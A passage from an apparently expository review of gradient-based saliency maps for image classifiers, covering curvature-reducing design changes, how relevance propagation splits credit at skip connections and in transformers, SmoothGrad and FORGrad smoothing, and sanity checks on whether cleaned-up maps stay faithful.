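| Softplus with weight penalty | 70.4 | 77.44% | 100 |
| Low-curvature design | 69.5 | 77.30% | 160 |
| Low-curvature design with gradient penalty | 25.3 | 77.29% | 350 |
| Adversarial training | 63.8 | 76.96% | 500 |

For a step of length 0.001, the gradient could change by about 27% in the standard network and 2.5% in the network with the lowest curvature. When Srinivas and colleagues added random noise to images, the gradients of low-curvature networks were about ten times as stable. They measured gradients of the loss rather than the logit, and did not measure graininess.

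Softplus with a weight penalty seems to offer the best trade-off in this table. It reduced curvature as much as the low-curvature design, without losing accuracy or taking longer to train. The gradient penalty brought a further improvement, but it changes the training objective, so the result is weaker evidence about architecture.

Adversarially trained networks may have the least grainy gradients. Jiang and Chen report a high-frequency ratio of about 0.28 for them, half that of the standard ResNet50. How much accuracy they lose depends on the strength of the alterations used in training. Srinivas and colleagues used weak alterations, and their network lost only half a point of accuracy. The adversarially trained ResNet50 in *Smooth Deep Saliency* was 18 points less accurate than the standard one.

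The table below lists the changes by the kind of noise they affect:

| Change | Kind of noise | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus instead of ReLU, small convolutional network | Graininess | Expected frequency .390 → .202 | Lower accuracy without a cap, size not stated |
| Leaving out batch normalisation | Graininess | Much less high-frequency power | Not measured; possibly less stable gradients in deep residual networks |
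| Leaving out skip connections | Graininess | Slightly less high-frequency power | Deep networks become harder to train |
| ViT-B16 instead of ResNet50 | Graininess | Expected frequency .263 → .222 | Not measured; many other differences |
| GELU instead of ReLU in ViT-B16 | Graininess | Expected frequency .239 → .248, slightly worse | Not measured |
| Softplus in VGG19 | Variation between training runs | Ratio of 0.585, with no matching ReLU network | Not measured |
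| B-cos layers in ResNet-50 | Attribution outside the object | Localisation 26.9% → 90.2%, with a different kind of map | 0.2 to 1.4 points of accuracy; up to 60% more computing time in early versions |
| Softplus with weight penalty | Instability between nearby inputs | Curvature 270.9 → 70.4 | None found |
| Low-curvature design with gradient penalty | Instability between nearby inputs | Curvature 270.9 → 25.3 | 0.1 points of accuracy; 3.5 times the training time |
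| Adversarial training | Instability between nearby inputs; graininess | Curvature 270.9 → 63.8; high-frequency ratio 0.55 → about 0.28 in other networks | 0.5 to 18 points of accuracy; 5 times the training time |

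## How should attribution be divided where a skip connection rejoins its block?

All the design changes above require a different network, but one can also keep the network and change the backward pass. Skip connections are an obvious place to try this, because credit has to be divided between the two branches that meet there. In a ReLU network such as a ResNet, multiplying the gradient by the activations already divides the credit exactly. The evidence that other divisions give better maps comes mainly from one ablation published in 2024. In transformers, the layers inside the blocks cause problems, but the addition itself does not.

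### The gradient copies, relevance divides

Let y = s + m, where s is the output of the skip connection and m is the output of the block. The derivative of y with respect to either one is 1, so the backward pass sends a full copy of the gradient down each branch and does not conserve its total. It adds the results at the block's input, which gives the factor I + J, where J is the block's Jacobian.

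Layer-wise relevance propagation instead treats the class score as a fixed amount to share out. If input i contributes zᵢⱼ to unit j, the basic rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

Under the conservation rule, the shares of each unit's relevance add up to one, so every layer has the same total relevance as the layer above it. Bias terms complicate this because they also contribute to the score and may take a share of the relevance.

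Suppose a block receives x = 3. The skip passes on 3, the block computes −x/3 = −1, and their sum, 2, is the class score. The gradient of the score is 1 with respect to each branch's output and 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 with respect to the input. Relevance propagation assigns (3/2) × 2 = 3 to the skip and (−1/2) × 2 = −1 to the block, which add up to the class score.

Multiplying the gradient by the input also gives 2/3 × 3 = 2, with the same 3 from the skip and −1 from the block. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) show in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* that the basic relevance rule is the same as Input × Gradient for any network of ReLU and max-pooling units. A new rule at the addition can therefore change a ResNet's maps, but the total is correct without it.

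### Splitting relevance in a ResNet

Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, extended relevance propagation to ResNet-50. Inside the layers they use the z⁺ rule, which divides each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions and ignores the negative ones. At each addition, they split the relevance R by the sizes of the two outputs:

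Rₛ = R · |s| / (|s| + |m|)

Rₘ = R · |m| / (|s| + |m|)

They compared this with an even split, and with sending all the relevance through the block wherever the skip is a plain identity. In the example, each rule gives a different answer:

| Rule | Skip (output 3) | Block (output −1) | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input × Gradient | 3 | −1 | A branch's contribution is its signed output |
| Ratio split | 1.5 | 0.5 | Size matters, but sign doesn't |
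| Even split | 1 | 1 | Both branches always matter equally |
| Identity skip dropped | 0 | 2 | Passing a feature on unchanged earns no credit |

All four rows add up to 2, so we can't use conservation to decide which rule is right. Otsuki and colleagues checked on 100 images that the total relevance at three depths matched the network's output. This confirms that their code conserves relevance, but the rules they rejected would pass the same test.

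The ratio split gives the block in the example positive relevance, as if it had supported the class, even though the block lowers the score. The advantage of the ratio split is numerical stability. If the block's output were −2.9, the sum would be only 0.1, and dividing a relevance of 2 in proportion to the signed contributions would give the skip 60 and the block −58. The ratio split gives them 1.02 and 0.98. Input × Gradient avoids such large values in another way, because the relevance that reaches a unit is proportional to the unit's output and shrinks with it.

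These are the scores on 1,000 ImageNet images:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation without splitting | 0.095 | 0.083 | 0.011 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.052 | 0.062 | −0.011 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.115 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.497 | 0.126 | 0.371 |
| Score-CAM | 0.488 | 0.133 | 0.355 |
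| Ratio split | 0.563 | 0.018 | 0.545 |

On photographs of birds, the ratio split scored 0.582 and the best baseline, Score-CAM, scored 0.457.

### Most of the gain came from rounding

The new method also includes a step unrelated to skip connections, called heat quantisation. Otsuki and colleagues found that their raw maps concentrated too much on irrelevant regions, so they divided the range of values into eight equal steps and rounded each pixel's value down to the nearest step. This raised the combined score from 0.376 to 0.510.

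This gain is strangely large, because insertion and deletion depend only on how the pixels rank, and rounding changes the ranking only by creating ties between pixels in the same step. Unless something else in the evaluation changed, the whole gain must come from the order in which the software handles tied pixels. If it goes row by row, for example, it reveals solid strips of the image instead of scattered specks, and a classifier may recognise the strips more easily.

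The ablation of the skip rule shows a much smaller effect:

| Identity skips | Split | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Even | 0.543 | 0.033 | 0.510 |
| Dropped | Ratio | 0.543 | 0.033 | 0.510 |
| Included | Even | 0.553 | 0.036 | 0.517 |
| Included | Ratio | 0.563 | 0.018 | 0.545 |

When the identity skips are dropped, the split applies only at the projection shortcuts, where the choice of rule made no difference to three decimal places. Including the identity skips added 0.007 with an even split and 0.035 with the ratio split. Judging by the table, most of the improvement seems to require both including these skips and using the ratio split, although Otsuki and colleagues conclude that including the skips matters more than the ratio.

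The quantisation test seems to have used a version without identity skips, since its final scores match the first two rows. Without rounding, that version scored 0.376, about the same as Grad-CAM. Rounding therefore accounts for about 0.134 of the method's 0.174 lead over Grad-CAM, and the treatment of identity skips for about 0.035. Otsuki and colleagues report no baseline with the same rounding, so the comparison with Grad-CAM is weak evidence for how relevance should be split. The ablation is better evidence, but it covers one network, one dataset and one run, and no replication seems to have appeared.

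### When the branches differ in scale

Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, wanted to avoid dividing by small sums altogether. In their rule, the contribution of input i through unit j is

zᵢⱼ = (1/Mⱼ) · wᵢⱼ · xᵢ · zⱼ

where Mⱼ is the number of inputs to the unit and zⱼ is the unit's own contribution to the class score. They describe this as conservation up to a factor. But the factor differs between units, because summing over the inputs multiplies zⱼ by the unit's weighted input. Units with large inputs therefore pass back more than their share.

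An identity skip leaves the contributions unchanged, while every layer inside the block rescales them. If each branch starts with a total of 10 and the block's layers shrink their branch's total to 0.01, the sum at the block's input comes almost entirely from the skip. At a projection shortcut, the skip's contributions also have gaps because the convolution passes over some positions.

Nyiri and Gibaru found visible artefacts in ResNet50 maps when they added the branches without correcting for this. They fix this by rescaling each branch's contributions so that the total at the start of the block equals the total at its end. In the example, they would multiply the block's part by 1,000. The rescaling assumes that the differences in scale come from the rule and not from the network. It also brings back the small divisors they wanted to avoid, since positive and negative contributions can cancel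 and leave a total close to zero, and they acknowledge that skip connections are an exception to their claim of avoiding them.

They show the artefacts in pictures and do not score the maps with and without rescaling. Other relevance rules did even worse on ResNet50. One common rule adds a small constant ε to the denominator. It overflowed unless ε was greater than 1, and its maps were poor when ε was that large. Of the fifth of pixels rated most relevant in one example image, 97% lay on the object with the relative method and 58% with the only remaining competitor.

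### What breaks the total in a transformer

Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, ask when the gradient accounts for a network's whole output. They call a function FullGrad-complete if

f(x) = ∇f · x + Σ (∂f/∂b) · b, over all bias terms b

Linear layers, ReLUs, average pooling and batch normalisation with stored statistics are complete. Sums and compositions of complete functions are also complete, and a skip connection is a sum, so a ResNet is complete almost everywhere.

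Transformers contain two kinds of operation that break this property. One is multiplying two inputs together, which leads to the result being counted twice. If the inputs are 2 and 3, the output is 6, but multiplying each input by its derivative and adding the results gives 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12. Attention contains such products because it computes weights from the image and multiplies them by values that also come from the image.

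Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, which it computes separately for each input. Because of this division, multiplying the vector by any positive number leaves the result unchanged, so the gradient in the direction of the input is zero. The products of gradient and input therefore add up to zero, apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the denominator.

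Suppose a skip contributes 3 to the output and its block contributes 1, with no bias terms. Input × Gradient then gives these totals at the block's input:

| Inside the block | Through the skip | Through the block | Sum | True output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only linear layers and ReLUs | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| A product of two linear branches | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Layer normalisation first | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

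Standard vision transformers put layer normalisation first in every block, so the block's positive and negative attributions cancel and the skip connection receives the whole total. Changing the split at the addition would not fix this, because the cancellation happens further down the branch.

LibraGrad corrects the backward pass of individual operations. Where both factors of a product are complete, it halves the gradient through each, so the 12 in the example becomes 6. Otherwise it treats one factor as a constant. In attention, it passes gradient only through the values, and in layer normalisation it treats the standard deviation as fixed. These corrections don't change the forward pass or the predictions, and they take no extra computing time.

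### Results across eight architectures

Mehri and colleagues tested LibraGrad on seven families of vision transformer and on MLP-Mixer, which has no attention. They removed image patches in order of relevance and took 100 minus the average accuracy, so a higher score is better. A segmentation score measures how well the map ranks the object above the background. These are averages over the seven transformers:

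| Method | Deletion, standard | Deletion, LibraGrad | Segmentation, standard | Segmentation, LibraGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × Gradient | 30.7 | 45.1 | 39.9 | 54.8 |
| Grad-CAM+ | 39.8 | 46.7 | 49.0 | 56.5 |
| GenAtt (six transformers) | 48.7 | 51.5 | 56.4 | 64.0 |
| FullGrad+ | 40.6 | 64.2 | 43.4 | 67.9 |

A random ranking scores 25.4 and 38.3. Grad-CAM+ combines Grad-CAM maps from several layers, and GenAtt mixes gradients with attention weights. FullGrad+ adds up Input × Gradient maps from all layers and includes the bias terms. Much of its lead over Input × Gradient must come from this summing, since both use the same corrected gradients.

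LibraGrad improves gradient methods on average but not in every case, although Mehri and colleagues say it improves them "universally". With LibraGrad, for example, the segmentation score of Grad-CAM+ fell from 60.3 to 46.7 on DeiT3-H, and the deletion score of Input × Gradient fell from 25.5 to 21.6 on X-rays with a standard transformer.

In an ablation on one transformer, EVA2-S, FullGrad+ had a deletion score of 48.0 with ordinary gradients and 71.7 with all corrections. Leaving out the correction for layer normalisation reduced the score to 49.9, while leaving out the one for attention reduced it only to 65.2. Without either, the score was 61.2, so correcting attention but not layer normalisation was worse than correcting neither. The corrections seem to compensate for each other's errors, so it is risky to judge any one of them in isolation.

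### Tests and criticism since 2025

*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) independently confirms the main part of this diagnosis. Its method, for transformers that reduce resolution in stages, uses the ordinary backward pass at residual additions because Input × Gradient already conserves relevance there. In five such networks, extending an earlier set of rules without correcting every normalisation layer made the total relevance collapse to zero or grow several times too large.

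The faulty maps still located objects well. A map whose values add up to zero still has a brightest point, so the pointing game can't detect the error. A method can even conserve less relevance and locate objects better. AttnLRP, a set of relevance rules for standard transformers, kept only 0.29 of the relevance in one ablation, compared with 0.82 when attention weights were treated as constants, but it located objects better on a standard transformer.

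*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) adopted LibraGrad to reduce noise in its gradients, and had to block the gradient through one more normalisation step. It used the method independently but did not replicate LibraGrad's benchmarks. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) reports AttnLRP for only one of its transformers, because its software has no suitable attention rules for the others.

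Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, object to fixed rules for the skip path. They argue that a block may leave some image patches almost unchanged and transform others strongly, so the split should depend on the image. Their method, GradSkip, gives the block this share of a layer's relevance:

β = Σ|g · O| / (Σ|g · O| + Σ|g · O′|)

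Here g is the gradient at the layer's output O, and O′ is the output of the previous layer. The formula is meant to send most of the relevance through the skip connection when a block adds little. But if O is the output after the addition, a block that adds nothing has O = O′ and still receives half the relevance. The formula also uses the same split for every patch in a layer, although it was justified on the grounds that patches differ.

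GradSkip scored 0.45 on insertion minus deletion for a standard transformer, against 0.29 for AttnLRP, when removed pixels were replaced with the grey mean colour. GradSkip also weights attention heads differently, and the ablations by Buratti and colleagues vary only those weights, so they don't show whether the new split helps.

Simpler rules are still in use. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) splits relevance evenly between residual branches and describes this as common practice. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025), which explains predictions of how long equipment will last, also splits relevance evenly and calls this the basic relevance rule. But the basic rule divides relevance in proportion to each branch's contribution, so the shares are equal only if the branches have equal outputs.

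### Relevance is not sensitivity

An exact division of the score need not tell us what would happen if a pixel changed. The two images from the two-pixel example show the difference:

| Map | At (0.50, 0.49) | At (0.50, 0.51) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, −1) | (0, 5) |
| Input × Gradient | (1.00, −0.49) | (0, 2.55) |
| z⁺ rule | (0.51, 0) | (0.49, 0.06) |

The hidden unit that switches on between the two images adds only 0.06 to the logit, so the z⁺ rule distributes only 0.06 of new relevance. Input × Gradient splits the same 0.06 into −1.00 for the first pixel, 3.06 for the second and −2 for the bias. The z⁺ map is much more stable, but it gives the second pixel almost no relevance at the point where the logit is most sensitive to it.

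Gibaru and Nyiri measured this difference in VGG-16. A random perturbation with a standard deviation of 0.00001 changed the map by 1.5% with the basic rule, and by 0.06% to 0.11% with the other rules they tested. VGG-16 has no skip connections, so the gain in stability came from the rules inside the layers. But ignoring negative contributions can make maps less specific to the class, as with RectGrad, whose clean maps hardly depended on it.

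LibraGrad's maps also stop measuring local sensitivity, so they can't reliably predict the effect of a small change to the image. Doubling the input of a layer normalisation leaves its output unchanged, but the corrected gradient predicts that the output will double. The correction gives the exact gradient of a simpler function, with the standard deviations and attention weights frozen at their values for this image. The maps can still show how the network assembled its score.

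LibraGrad changes nothing in a ReLU ResNet, because the network is already complete. Mehri and colleagues suggest that completeness explains why gradient methods worked well on convolutional networks, but ResNet maps are still noisy, so completeness is not enough to prevent noise. Nishankar and colleagues similarly observe that the simplest version of their method conserves relevance but is noisy from pixel to pixel. They therefore give positive weights extra influence, which smooths the map and biases it towards evidence for the class.

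## Is the noise an error or a true property of the model?

A noisy gradient map correctly shows how the logit responds to very small changes in the image. But it can be a poor guide to what drives the prediction, which often depends on larger changes. Methods that clean up the map replace an exact measurement of the response to tiny changes with an approximate measurement of the response to larger ones. It is hard to test whether the cleaner map is better, and the usual tests have serious weaknesses.

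### Two readings of a grainy map

One reason to treat the specks as a true property of the model is that a derivative involves no approximation. If it is large at a background pixel, brightening that pixel very slightly does change the logit. Mehrpanah and colleagues cite attacks that fool a network by altering a single pixel as a sign that ReLU networks sometimes rely on isolated pixels. The graininess also depends on the network. For example, smooth activations reduce it even though the map is computed the same way.

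The case against gradient maps as explanations starts from an experiment by Smilkov and colleagues in 2017. They moved in small steps from a photograph to a copy with added random noise of standard deviation 0.01. A person can't tell the two images apart, and the network classified every image along the way correctly. But the derivatives for a single pixel swung widely, even relative to the largest derivative in the image. Because the map changes this much while the prediction stays the same, it can't explain much about that prediction.

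A derivative can also understate a feature's importance. Sarpong and Commey point out that an important feature can have a gradient near zero where the function is locally flat. For example, if a logit rises with a pixel's brightness up to 0.5 and then levels off, the derivative at 0.9 is zero, although turning the pixel black would lower the logit.

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) tested whether pixels with larger derivatives matter more for the prediction, using both real data and artificial images with known informative features. They generally did not in ordinarily trained networks, but consistently did in adversarially robust ones. This result gives some support to both readings. An ordinary network's gradient ranks pixels poorly by relevance, but differentiation alone can't be the cause, since the same calculation works on robust networks.

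### SmoothGrad averages over similar images

SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues proposed, adds independent Gaussian noise to every pixel value, computes the gradient for the noisy copy, and repeats this n times. The map is the average of the n gradients:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ ∇z(x + noise)

Here z is the logit of the chosen class. Smilkov and colleagues judged by eye that a noise level of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked best, and that using more than 50 copies made little further difference. They found the largest improvements for objects on a uniform background.

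In the two-pixel network, when the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the second hidden unit is on in 46% of the noisy copies of (0.50, 0.49) and 54% of those of (0.50, 0.51). Averaging the gradients over the copies gives about (1.05, 1.78) and (0.90, 2.24), which reduces the distance between the two maps from 6.3 to about 0.5.

At the first image, the plain gradient for the second pixel is −1, but this slope holds only for tiny changes. If the pixel moves from 0.1 below its current value to 0.1 above it, the logit rises from 0.61 to 0.95, an average slope of 1.7, which is close to SmoothGrad's 1.78.

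### Why differentiation amplifies ripples and averaging removes them

Suppose a class score depends on two pixels through two waves:

score = sin(x₁) + 0.05 · sin(40x₂)

The second wave is much weaker than the first but 40 times as fine. The derivative of sin(kx) is k · cos(kx), so differentiation multiplies every wave by its frequency k. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ multiplies it by e^(−k²σ²/2), which is close to 1 for slow waves and close to 0 for fast ones. With σ = 0.1, the sizes of the two waves are:

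| Pixel | In the score | In the gradient | In the averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 0.995 |
| x₂ | 0.05 | 2 | 0.0007 |

Differentiation amplifies fine ripples more than coarse ones, which makes it a high-pass filter, and averaging is a low-pass filter because it removes fine ripples. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* proves both statements more generally and notes that together the two operations form a band-pass filter. In the example, the combined factor k · e^(−k²σ²/2) is largest at k = 1/σ, so the noise level determines which ripples dominate the map. Without noise, x₂ can look twice as important as x₁, but with σ = 0.1 it almost vanishes. The paper therefore recommends choosing the noise level by a fixed rule or combining maps from many levels.

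The figure of 0.0007 would require an unlimited number of copies. With 50 copies, the random remainder for x₂ is about 0.2.

The filter argument also requires averaging signed derivatives. Sarpong and Commey show that the signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose score at each image is the original score averaged over the noise. Averaging absolute values breaks this relationship. Squares don't cancel either, although *On Spectral Properties* also treats their average as a band-pass filter. In the example, the average squared derivative for x₂ stays close to 2 with this much noise. *DAVE* (2026) uses the same kind of averaging for vision transformers, but applies it to an effective matrix instead of the raw gradient.

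These frequencies describe how the score changes with pixel values, not how the map changes across the image. SmoothGrad makes a map less grainy only if the derivatives at neighbouring pixels fluctuate separately from one noisy copy to the next, so that averaging shrinks the differences between them. A linear classifier has the same gradient for every noisy copy, so if its weights form a checkerboard, SmoothGrad leaves the checkerboard unchanged.

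### The explanation gap

Mehrpanah and colleagues treat a cleaned-up map as the gradient of a different model, which they call a surrogate. Their explanation gap is the squared distance between the gradients of the original model f and the surrogate f̃, added up over the data:

gap = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

Because the surrogate is usually implicit, they estimate the gap from the change in expected frequency:

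ΔEF = |EF(plain gradient) − EF(cleaned-up map)|

These are their 2025 results for SmoothGrad, scaled by 10⁴. Some gaps differ from the subtraction by .001, presumably because of rounding.

| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, ReLU | .390 | .286 | .104 |
| Small convolutional network, softplus | .202 | .196 | .005 |
| ResNet50 | .263 | .247 | .017 |
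| ViT-B16 | .222 | .221 | .001 |

The gap for ResNet50 is much smaller than for the small ReLU network, but Mehrpanah and colleagues caution against comparing gaps across datasets.

A change in expected frequency is not a fair measure of unfaithfulness, because very different maps can have the same expected frequency. The smooth 4 by 4 map from the discussion of graininess is bright on the right half, and its mirror image is bright on the left. They disagree at every pixel but have the same expected frequency, so the estimated gap between them is zero. Mehrpanah and colleagues count insensitivity to shifts and rotations as an advantage of their measure, but it also means that a map can highlight the wrong part of the image without increasing the estimated gap. Replacing pixel values with ranks hides further differences.

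Integrated Gradients has an estimated gap of only 0.007 in the small ReLU network. Because it multiplies averaged gradients by pixel values, its map could differ greatly from the plain gradient without being much more or less grainy. The estimate makes sense only for methods that remove fine detail and change nothing else, because its derivation assumes this.

The estimate isn't necessary for SmoothGrad. Its map is already the gradient of a known surrogate, up to sampling error, so one could subtract the map from the plain gradient to measure the gap directly.

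Even an exact gap would not settle whether the noise is an error. The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition, so judging a map by its gap means assuming that the plain gradient is correct. In the two-pixel network, SmoothGrad has a large gap at the first image but still describes changes of 0.1 better than the plain gradient does.

### FORGrad filters the map itself

FORGrad, which Muzellec and colleagues proposed in 2024, removes fine detail across the image. It takes the Fourier transform of the gradient, deletes all frequencies above a cut-off and transforms the rest back. Unlike SmoothGrad, it would erase a fine checkerboard pattern from a linear classifier's gradient, even if the classifier was built to detect that pattern. Using FORGrad therefore requires evidence that the fine detail doesn't matter.

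Muzellec and colleagues looked for this evidence with a Taylor approximation, which uses the gradient to predict the network's output after a change ε to the image:

f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ε · ∇f(x)

Muzellec and colleagues compared the error in predicting the output from the original gradient, from gradients filtered at various cut-offs, and from uninformative controls such as zeros, uniform noise and a shuffled gradient. The filtered gradients predicted the output nearly as well as the original, and much better than the controls. ConvNeXt and a vision transformer gave similar results. They conclude that the high frequencies are uninformative and can count as noise.

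Whether that follows depends on the pattern of the change. Suppose the gradient at four neighbouring pixels is (3, 1, 3, 1), and filtering turns it into (2, 2, 2, 2):

| Change to the pixels | Predicted by the original | Predicted by the filtered gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.4 | 0 |

A test that uses smooth changes to the image can't show what the gradient's fine detail does. Muzellec and colleagues describe how they varied the size of the changes but don't describe the spatial pattern. Their results make it more likely that the changes were smooth. The lowest cut-off, 5 cycles per image, keeps well under 1% of the possible waves. If the changes had looked like static, the gradient filtered at that cut-off should have done little better than a gradient of all zeros, unless those few waves held most of the original gradient's power.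 The test is therefore good evidence that one can filter the map to study smooth changes, such as a shift in lighting, but weak evidence that one can filter it to study changes to individual pixels.

To choose the cut-off, they tried values from 224 (no filtering) downwards on 1,280 ImageNet images and kept the one with the highest insertion minus deletion. They did this separately for each network and attribution method, then measured the improvement on 1,280 other images. They also measured fidelity, which hides random sets of pixels and checks whether the class score drops more when the hidden pixels have higher attributions. These are the results for ResNet50, where higher is better for both measures:

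| Method | Insertion minus deletion | With FORGrad | Fidelity | With FORGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

VarGrad, which shows the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of an image, got slightly worse, so the improvement is not quite as consistent as Muzellec and colleagues describe. RISE, which needs no gradients but runs the network on many masked copies of each image, still did best with 0.41. It took 626 seconds for 100 images, compared with 0.89 seconds for the filtered plain gradient.

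### The same score chose the filter and judged it

Testing on new images largely rules out overfitting to the first 1,280 images, which is unlikely anyway because FORGrad adjusts a single number for each combination of network and method. But if maps can score higher on insertion minus deletion for reasons other than faithfulness, a cut-off that maximises the score will benefit from this on any set of images.

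The score may favour smooth maps because they reveal connected pieces of the object. Muzellec and colleagues tested this with random maps. A smooth blob in a random place scored −0.018, and the same pixels scattered over the image scored 0.041, so smoothness alone doesn't raise the score. But a randomly placed blob often misses the object, so we can't tell from this test whether joining up specks that are already in roughly the right place raises the score without making the map more faithful. This may be why rounding improved the score of the relevance maps for ResNet-50.

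According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), the score depends on the values that replace the removed pixels, the number of pixels changed at a time, and the choice between the predicted and the true class. Changing any of these could change the cut-off.

Fidelity was not used to choose the cut-off, and applying the cut-off hardly changed it. Muzellec and colleagues attribute this to the fidelity measure's bias towards fine detail, since the scattered random maps scored 0.31 and the blobs only 0.14. This is plausible, but the real gradient scored only 0.39, so the measure provides little evidence for either side. The maps also changed less when the images were slightly altered, with the plain gradient's instability falling from 0.67 to 0.53. But blurring tends to make any map more stable, whether or not the map is correct.

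*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* trains networks to produce pixel rankings that score well on insertion and deletion. Because the networks are trained for these scores, a high score is not independent evidence that the map is right.

### A clean map can come from random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They randomized the weights of Inception v3, a trained ImageNet classifier, one block at a time from the logits down to the layers nearest the pixels. After each of the 17 steps, they compared the new map with the original.

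As the learned weights were progressively randomized, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. The much cleaner maps from Guided Backpropagation barely changed, even when no learned weights were left. Results for gradient × input and Integrated Gradients were mixed. The outline of a bird remained visible for many steps because both methods multiply by the pixel values. The ranking of pixels by magnitude also stayed similar, but the correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost immediately.

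In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the digit's shape was now unrelated to its label.

A convolution followed by ReLUs can outline objects without any training. Suppose a network slides a filter with the arbitrary weights (−2, 1, 2) along a row of pixels, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. For a row with one edge, the gradient is:

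```
pixels      3   3   3   3   1   1   1   1
gradient    1   1   3   2  -2  -1   1   1
```

In the flat areas, all the ReLUs are on and every pixel has the same gradient. Near the edge, two of the ReLUs switch off and the gradient differs from the gradient in the flat areas. Adebayo and colleagues derive the same effect for images, and show that an untrained edge detector produces images strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

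The results of these tests depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed. Passing doesn't make Guided Backpropagation trustworthy for photographs of a single object, where a mere outline of the object looks like a good explanation.

FORGrad did not change the outcome of the randomisation test for any method, so a filtered plain gradient is cleaner and still depends on the learned weights. The test also gives further reason to doubt the insertion-minus-deletion score. On ResNet50, Guided Backpropagation scored 0.31 and the unfiltered plain gradient only 0.18, even though Guided Backpropagation's maps depend little on what the network has learned.

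### Averaging over networks explains the data

Graininess and instability describe the maps of a single network, but maps also differ between networks trained on the same data. Woerl and colleagues removed much of this variation by averaging maps over many training runs. If the runs are independent, the signal-to-noise ratio of the average grows with the square root of the number of runs. Averaging maps from 30 or 50 networks raises the ratio by factors of about 5.5 and 7, respectively. With 30 networks, the plain gradient's ratios of 0.44 to 0.59 would become 2.4 to 3.2.

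SmoothGrad can't replace this, because it averages over images and keeps the network fixed. Woerl and colleagues applied it to Integrated Gradients, with these training-run ratios on Imagenette in 2023:

| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.470 |

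The three rows use different numbers of images, so small differences mean little. But SmoothGrad did not raise the ratio for any of these networks. It helped slightly on CIFAR-10.

The average of the signed gradients is the exact gradient of the networks' average logit, so it correctly describes the ensemble but not necessarily any member. If nine out of ten networks recognise a horse by its shape and the tenth by a watermark in the corner, the average map shows the watermark at a tenth of its strength. This is an improvement for someone who wants to know what horses look like, but it hides the tenth network's fault from someone about to use that network.

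Woerl and colleagues have the first kind of user in mind. For example, a researcher may train a classifier to predict the course of a disease from tissue images, to learn which features of the tissue matter. The classifier is only a tool, so anything that changes with the random seed is noise. But averaging doesn't remove everything unrelated to the disease. If every copy has the same strided layers, their grid pattern can survive in the average, and so can a watermark that all the copies learned to use.

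### Which map fits which question

Whether the noise is an error depends on what the map is for:

| Question | Suitable map | How to treat the noise |
|---|---|---|
| How would the logit respond to a tiny change in these pixels? | Plain gradient | It is part of the answer |
| Which pixels matter for random changes of a given size? | SmoothGrad with noise of that size | Detail that averages out is an error |
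| Which regions matter for smooth changes? | Gradient with a low-pass filter | Fine detail is irrelevant |
| Does this network rely on a shortcut? | A map of this network that depends on its learned weights | Graininess is a nuisance, but differences from other networks may be the answer |
| Which features of the data predict the class? | Average over many trained networks | Differences between training runs are errors |

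The exact gradient is also the right choice for studying small adversarial changes, which can exploit detail that a filter removes. That detail includes the grid patterns from strides, which seem to be partly real, judging by the smoother surrogates' worse deletion scores.

A grainy map can be good enough to find a shortcut. *Introduction to Computer Vision* describes a test in which every automobile in the training set had a small white marker in the top left corner. On marked test images, the brightest point of the plain gradient map fell on the marker in 96% of cases, compared with 100% for Grad-CAM. On unmarked images, the brightest point was still in that corner in 56% of cases, compared with 92% for Grad-CAM. The gradient's 56% need not be an error, because slightly brightening one pixel of an empty corner may not be enough to trigger whatever detects the marker. But someone with only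 unmarked images could easily miss the shortcut using the gradient alone.
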